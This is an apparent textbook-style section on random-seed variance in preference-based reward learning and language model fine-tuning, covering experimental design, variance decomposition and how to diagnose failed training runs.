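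Researchers should choose which seeds to report before seeing the results. Henderson and colleagues found papers that averaged only the best few of several runs. A method that succeeds a third of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, so reporting only the best of five makes an unreliable method look reliable.

Deploying the best-scoring agent is fine, but its score in the selection round will be too high an estimate of its performance. Clary and colleagues add that choosing by the highest single score favours agents whose results vary a lot. Testing the chosen agent on new games gives a fairer estimate.

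### Finding where the variation comes from

To find which source of chance makes results differ between runs, a researcher can give each source in the first table its own random number generator, then vary one seed over ten runs and hold the others fixed.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied two sources of randomness in language model training, separately and together, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but the result is consistent with the idea that any small disturbance early in training produces most of the variation. If so, removing one source of randomness hardly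 makes a run more predictable.

The preference loop complicates such tests. With a fixed seed for clip sampling, the software might always pick the 12th and 80th clips in the pool, but those clips show different behaviour once the policies differ. A cleaner test is to save the complete state of a run, including both networks and all labels, and continue it several times with new seeds. If all continuations from the 100th label end differently but all those from the 300th end alike, random events between those two points determined the outcome, and extra labels or exploration would help most there.

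A *nested design* separates variation in the learned reward from variation in the agents trained on it. The researcher repeats reward learning $K$ times, freezes each reward model and trains $J$ relearners on it. The average over all relearners then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{KJ}$$

$\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between reward models, and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between relearners that share a reward model. The average variance within each group of $J$ relearners estimates $\sigma_A^2$. Subtracting $\sigma_A^2/J$ from the variance of the group averages estimates $\sigma_R^2$.

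Suppose ten reward models are each used to train five relearners, the design McKinney and colleagues used, and 40 of the 50 relearners succeed. The ten failures could all come from two bad reward models, or each reward model could have one relearner that failed by chance. The success rate is 80% either way, but the first case calls for better comparisons and the second for a more reliable learning algorithm.

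Treating the 50 results as independent gives a standard error of 6 percentage points. If two bad reward models caused all the failures, the experiment contains only ten independent results, and the standard error is 13 points. Adding relearners can't reduce this larger error, because more relearners shrink only the second term of the formula.

The best number of relearners depends on what each part costs. If a reward-learning run costs $c_R$ and a relearner costs $c_A$, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

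$$J=\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_R}\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_A}}$$

When the two standard deviations are equal and learning a reward model costs nine times as much as training a relearner, perhaps because people supply the labels, three relearners per reward model are best. If the costs are also equal, one relearner per reward model is enough to estimate the average, but separating the two variances takes at least two relearners per model.

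### Finding out why a run failed

A failed run may have explored too little, fitted the reward badly or contained a bug. The curve of the true reward looks much the same in all three cases. It can even look like successful training, as Henderson and colleagues found in a simulated swimming task where agents curled up and flailed for a return of about 130. Watching a video of every run takes a few minutes and catches such failures.

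The reward model's accuracy can also look fine when training is failing. Rahtz spent a couple of months on training runs that didn't work because of mistakes in normalising the rewards and the pixels, and the reward model's accuracy was fine throughout. Later, Rahtz noticed that *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was switching off different parts for the two clips in a pair. Correcting this broke training completely, again with no visible change in accuracy.

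The most useful preparation is a fixed set of clips that includes good behaviour from a successful run or an agent trained on the true reward. If a run fails, its reward model can then score these clips. Training a few agents on the true reward with the same algorithm and settings also helps.

| What the logs show | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Agents trained on the true reward fail about as often | The learning algorithm or its exploration, rather than the learned reward |
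| The good clips get low scores, and the labels contain few or no comparisons with such behaviour | The agent explored too little while the person was labelling |
| The good clips get low scores despite many correct labels on such behaviour | The reward model fitted badly, or it receives the wrong input |
| The good clips get high scores, but the rewards that reach the agent are nearly constant or on the wrong scale | A bug between the reward model and the agent, such as faulty normalisation |
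| The good clips get high scores, the rewards reach the agent intact, and policy entropy is near zero | The policy collapsed before the reward improved |

The log should record the rewards the agent actually receives, with their average and spread, as well as the reward model's raw output. Rahtz found that policy entropy was a much more sensitive sign of whether training was progressing than reward per episode.

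If every seed fails, a bug or an unsuitable setting is more likely than bad luck. If only some fail, comparing the logs of a failed run and a successful one up to the point where they diverge is usually more informative than studying the failed run alone. Occasional success doesn't rule out a bug, since a mistake in the code can make training unreliable without causing every run to fail.

### Seeds in language model training

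Language models start from a capable policy, so a run is less likely to miss good behaviour altogether, but results still vary with the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds, which changed only some initial weights and the order of the data. The spread between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

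The spread between seeds also depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models, with three seeds each, along five paths that combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. On a score for agreement with Democratic positions, the typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. GRPO may add randomness because the model samples new responses during training, much as a robot produces its own clips. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained a model to describe another network's internal activity, the gain from DPO was much larger than its variation over five seeds.

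Reward models with similar accuracy can still give different rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers on top of one frozen language model and found substantial disagreement among them, even in how much more reward they gave one response than another to the same prompt. A constant offset between the models would cancel in that difference, so they had learned different preferences.

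Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, tracked such differences through to the trained policy. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with four seeds per size. At every size, the reward model's accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between seeds. The average reward varied much more, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 2.4, although part of this variation comes from an offset that normalisation removes.

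Two of the runs with the smallest model then produced bad policies. These policies scored higher on the training objective than those from the other runs, but they ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The reward models' overall accuracy had given no sign of the problem. Because Huang and colleagues changed the seed for the whole pipeline, the results don't show whether those two runs had worse reward models or worse luck in policy training. Training several policies on each of the four reward models would show which.
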